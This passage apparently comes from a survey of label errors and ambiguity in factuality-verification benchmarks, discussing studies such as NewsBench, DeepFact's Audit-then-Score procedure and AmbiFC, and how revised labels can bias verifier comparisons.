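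People would have taken too long to read every example, so four language models checked them all. In about 40% of cases, at least one model's verdict differed from the human label. Three automatic judges then checked whether the models' reasoning covered the whole statement, led to the verdict, and was sound at each step. Only the 344 examples whose reasoning passed all three tests went to human readers.

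Two of the researchers read each of these, spending about four minutes per example. If both saw nothing debatable and found the model's reasoning correct, they counted the original label as wrong. If both saw nothing debatable but found the reasoning incorrect, they counted a model error. They treated the rest as ambiguous, after rechecking many of them for mistakes. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 model errors, so the model was clearly wrong in about one in five cases where it gave a well-argued reason for rejecting a label.

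The most common source of ambiguity (38%) was incomplete or indirect information in the document, such as only part of a name that the statement gives in full. Another 30% came from wording with several possible meanings, 20% from background knowledge, and 10% from numbers, such as whether "1000" matches "1000.3". One case depended on whether "United" and "Red Devils" meant the same football club. A reader who knows Manchester United's nickname would accept the statement, but another careful reader might not.

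Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. The table shows macro-F1 scores for the five verifiers that had ranked highest on the original labels. MiniCheck is a small model trained for fact-checking, and the others are general-purpose models.

| Verifier | Original labels | Cleaned labels | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
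| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck went from slightly ahead of o1 to four points behind, but the method probably exaggerates the change. An example could enter the ambiguous set only if at least one of the four models had rejected its label, so models similar to those four were likely to score badly on that set and gain more than MiniCheck when it was removed. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may label many examples the same way.

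The search also missed any wrong label that all four models accepted. About 16% of the examples were mislabeled or ambiguous, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the full datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the sample.

Even with good labels, a single accuracy figure doesn't show which claims a verifier gets wrong. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared two verifiers with balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%. On 5 of 14 datasets, the two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged as unsupported. All the verifiers in the study also tended to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the source and to accept unsupported claims that copied its wording. Evaluators should therefore report errors on paraphrases and near-copies separately.

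### When experts apply different standards

Experts may also disagree when they have the same facts. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience judge claims from AI answers about politics and current events. The rule was to mark a claim "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicted it and "true" otherwise, so "true" covered unsettled claims as well as supported ones. At least two experts judged each claim in the test set, and a more senior expert settled any disagreement.

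The experts agreed only moderately on the claims, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 on those used to develop the rule and 0.39 on the test set. They agreed much better on whether a whole answer was politically neutral (0.72), for which the project had a detailed flowchart. Their written explanations showed that most disagreements about claims were over how strictly to apply the rule. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could read the same government statements and still disagree about whether they justified "most".

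An AI judge then labeled about 300 test claims, of which 20% were false. It was right about 74% of the time. A program that called every claim true would have been right 80% of the time but would have caught no false claims, while the published averages imply that the judge caught about three-quarters of them. The judge's "true" verdicts matched the experts' labels about 90% of the time, and its "false" verdicts matched them half the time or slightly less. Part of this gap arises because true claims were four times as common, so the judge had many more chances to reject a true claim than to accept a false one.

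Some of the apparent false alarms were the experts' mistakes. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. Wilde and colleagues conclude that roughly 85% of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible. This standard is generous, because under the project's own rule an ambiguous claim counts as true. The review also left out claims that the judge and the experts had both called true, some of which may be false.

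The test claims were probably much harder than ordinary ones. The judge rejected about a quarter of the true claims in the test, but it marked only 0.9% to 4.3% of claims as false when it graded four leading models. Correcting those scores with the test's error rates and the formula from the previous section would give nonsense. To make that correction, an evaluator needs labels for a random sample of the claims being scored.

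### Specialists and hidden test claims

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. In a pilot for DeepFact, Huang and colleagues noticed that second annotators often deferred to the first when a topic was slightly outside their specialty. This raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. For the main study, the researchers included claims with known answers among those the experts labeled.

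The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with a peer-reviewed, first-author paper in the area they were checking. Each expert wrote six research questions, which three AI research systems answered with long reports. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers sampled 40 claims per report, favoring those central to its argument or doubted by an automatic checker. The experts knew that the sample included hidden tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

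Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were hidden tests. The researchers made 120 of these false by altering sentences from the reports. In one, they swapped the findings of two studies. In another, they changed a rate of about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. The other 23 hidden tests were narrow, cited statements that a language model and then a person had confirmed.

Without AI verdicts, the experts correctly labeled 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%). Since 84% of these claims were false, someone who always answered "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The experts' score therefore mostly measures how often they noticed a planted error. They missed 56 of the 120 errors if they labeled all 23 true claims correctly, and 33 if they labeled all the true claims incorrectly. So even in their own fields, they overlooked between 28% and 47% of the planted errors.

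### Letting models challenge the labels

Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call Audit-then-Score, which treats each label as open to revision:

1. A model checks every claim. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
2. An expert compares the model's argument with the existing one, and changes the label if the model's is stronger.
3. The researchers score the model against the revised labels.

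The team ran this three times after the experts' first round, with a stronger challenger each time. SmolAgents is a general research agent, and DeepFact-Eval is the team's verifier.

| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
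| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The whole benchmark, including a separate set of computer science claims, took over 400 hours of expert work. The first round took by far the most time. The time per claim fell by about 70% between the first round and the last, because later rounds had fewer disputes and the experts already knew the reports. The evaluator can save more time by having experts review only some of the disputes. In a simulation where experts reviewed a random three-quarters of them in each round, final accuracy was 89.5%.

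The next table shows how the first challenger affected the experts' answers on the hidden claims. The counts come from the published percentages.

| Expert at first | Model | Expert afterwards | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 (44.8%) |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 (13.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 (2.8%) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 (22.4%) |
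| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 (5.6%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 (11.2%) |

The experts changed their answer in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the model was right, but kept it in 19 of the 23 where they were right and the model was wrong, so they weren't simply copying the model. As a result, their revised answers (80.4%) were more accurate than either their first answers or the model's (72.7%). But when both were wrong, nothing in the procedure prompted the experts to look again, and they corrected none of those 16 labels, which made up more than half of the 28 errors left after that round.

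The share of correct labels in the benchmark could be lower than the final accuracy of 90.9%. If the experts ended up recognizing 95% of false claims but only 70% of true ones, they would score 91% on the hidden claims, which were mostly false. Among the other claims in the test set, only 27% were unsupported according to the final labels. If that share is right, the same experts would be correct on about 77% of those claims. Experts who only became more suspicious from round to round would also have improved on the hidden set. Using equal numbers of true and false hidden claims, and reporting accuracy separately for each, would show whether this happened.

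### Do revised labels drift towards the models?

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revision could gradually fit a benchmark to the reasoning style and search habits of the participating models. If experts accept a few dozen of DeepFact-Eval's weaker arguments, its score rises even though it has not improved.

Several features of the study reduce this risk. The experts labeled every claim on their own before seeing a model's verdict. They didn't know how good each model was, and the researchers told them that both the models' verdicts and their own labels contained mistakes. The answers to the hidden claims were fixed in advance, so models couldn't influence them, and the rise from 60.8% to 90.9% can't come from changes to the answer key. But models could still influence the labels for the other 478 claims, which weren't fixed in advance.

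About a month later, the experts labeled those claims again, and 92.7% of their verdicts matched the earlier ones. They could see all the models' verdicts and arguments, so this tested whether their labels were consistent, not whether they judged independently. Other AI agents will mostly judge future updates, and Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever more than 5% of the labels have changed. They also number each version of the benchmark so that nobody compares scores based on different labels.

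The comparison between verifiers remains open to the objection. SmolAgents challenged the labels in one round and still scored only 68.8% on the final version, so challenging doesn't guarantee a good result. But DeepFact-Eval challenged them in two rounds, while SAFE, VERISCORE and GPT-Researcher never did. Huang and colleagues didn't let these three challenge the labels because none had beaten DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. This saved expert time, but a verifier that is weaker overall can still be right about particular claims. In another of the team's experiments, pairs of models reviewed each other's verdicts, and the combined result was better than the reviewed model's alone, even when the reviewer was the weaker model. Letting the other three verifiers challenge the labels might therefore have raised their scores.

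Reviewing only the claims on which the verifier and the label disagree creates a further bias. It can only raise the verifier's score, because it never examines the claims on which both are wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed DeepFact-Eval's disagreements with older datasets and found some real mistakes in the labels. For example, a dataset of scientific claims marked as true that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, although the cited study had ruled out an association only for the gene's common variants. Accounting for such cases raised DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy on that dataset from 84.6% to 94.7%.

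*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) has the same weakness. In two sets of summaries, two people rejudged examples where models had disagreed with the labels, and the models' accuracy rose under the new labels. The reviewers did not automatically side with the models, though. When GPT alone disagreed with the label, they agreed with GPT in only 8% of cases in one set and 30% in the other.

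Other projects have used stricter safeguards, which a factuality benchmark could adopt:

- In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their authors, annotators see a model's answer only after recording their own.
- For *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, two models label each claim and a person settles their disagreements without knowing which model gave which label. The order is random, and the person can choose a third label, which happened in about one in ten disputes.
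- The annotators for *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), who corrected two logic datasets, never saw the output of the models under test.

None of these catches an error that everyone shares. To find such errors, someone also has to check a random sample of the undisputed labels. This should preferably be a specialist who has not seen any model's argument.

Wrong labels can also reveal that a model has adapted to a benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam design to find suspicious labels. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. One leading model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, while similar models agreed with 38%, so the leading model may have seen the benchmark in training. If a benchmark's labels can be revised, the same suspicion would apply to a verifier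 that often agrees with labels later shown to be wrong.

### Error or ambiguity

DeepFact assumes that disagreement means someone is wrong and that better evidence will show who. JSFactCheckBench makes a similar assumption when it lets one annotator's evidence override two votes of "not enough information". This assumption suits planted errors because each has a known answer, but many ordinary claims don't have one.

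*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) turned yes-or-no questions from real searches into about 11,000 claims and had people check them against Wikipedia. One claim was "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." According to Wikipedia, the difference is that the sweet kind contains basil. A cook might call the claim false, while a shopper who only wants to avoid the hot kind might call it true. In 15% of cases, one section of an article supported a claim and another refuted it. For instance, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true for the UK but false for the United States.

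Five people judged each section that seemed to contain evidence. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.36 overall but 0.52 for article introductions, where relevant facts are easier to find, so part of the disagreement probably came from missed evidence. In this first version of the dataset, an algorithm merged the judgments into a single label and the researchers dropped the most uncertain 5%.

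The 2024 version, *AmbiFC*, keeps the individual judgments. If three people mark a claim as supported and two as refuted, the label is 60% supported and 40% refuted, and a verifier scores best when its probabilities are close to those. A verifier that gives either answer a 99% probability loses points, which seems right for the sausage claim.

But carelessness can produce the same split. If two of five annotators overlook a planted error, the claim is still false, and a verifier should not give it a 40% chance of being true. Keeping every judgment also requires several annotators per claim, which is expensive for answers that only specialists can check.

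Asking annotators why they disagree is more informative than counting votes. The experts' explanations in *NewsBench* revealed the differences in strictness, which the labels alone could not have shown. *AVeriTeC* (2023) sends disputed claims through a second round of checking, with an extra label for claims that are too vague, such as "Ohio is the best state". In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), annotators judging whether one sentence entails another could recognize ambiguous examples without seeing anyone else's answers, and the ambiguity explained much of the variation in their labels.

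If a claim has two reasonable readings, the evaluator can write out both and label each. Staliunaite and Vlachos (2025) argue for something similar in *Dis2Dis*, where the task is to rewrite an ambiguous claim so that it states one interpretation that the evidence clearly supports. "The legal drinking age is 18" would become "The legal drinking age in the UK is 18." The rewritten claim is more useful to a reader than a 60–40 split, but it changes what the original answer stated. If the answer was about the United States, the rewritten claim would hide an error.

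Evaluators can reasonably correct a label when new evidence settles the disagreement, and keep all the judgments when informed annotators still disagree after seeing the same evidence. They can then report results for clear and ambiguous claims separately. Seo and colleagues deleted the ambiguous claims from their cleaned set, which makes verifiers easier to compare but shows little about how they handle such claims in real answers. Merging ambiguous claims into the main score is also risky. About 9% of the examples in that study were ambiguous, so a two-point lead for one verifier could depend entirely on which readings the annotators chose.
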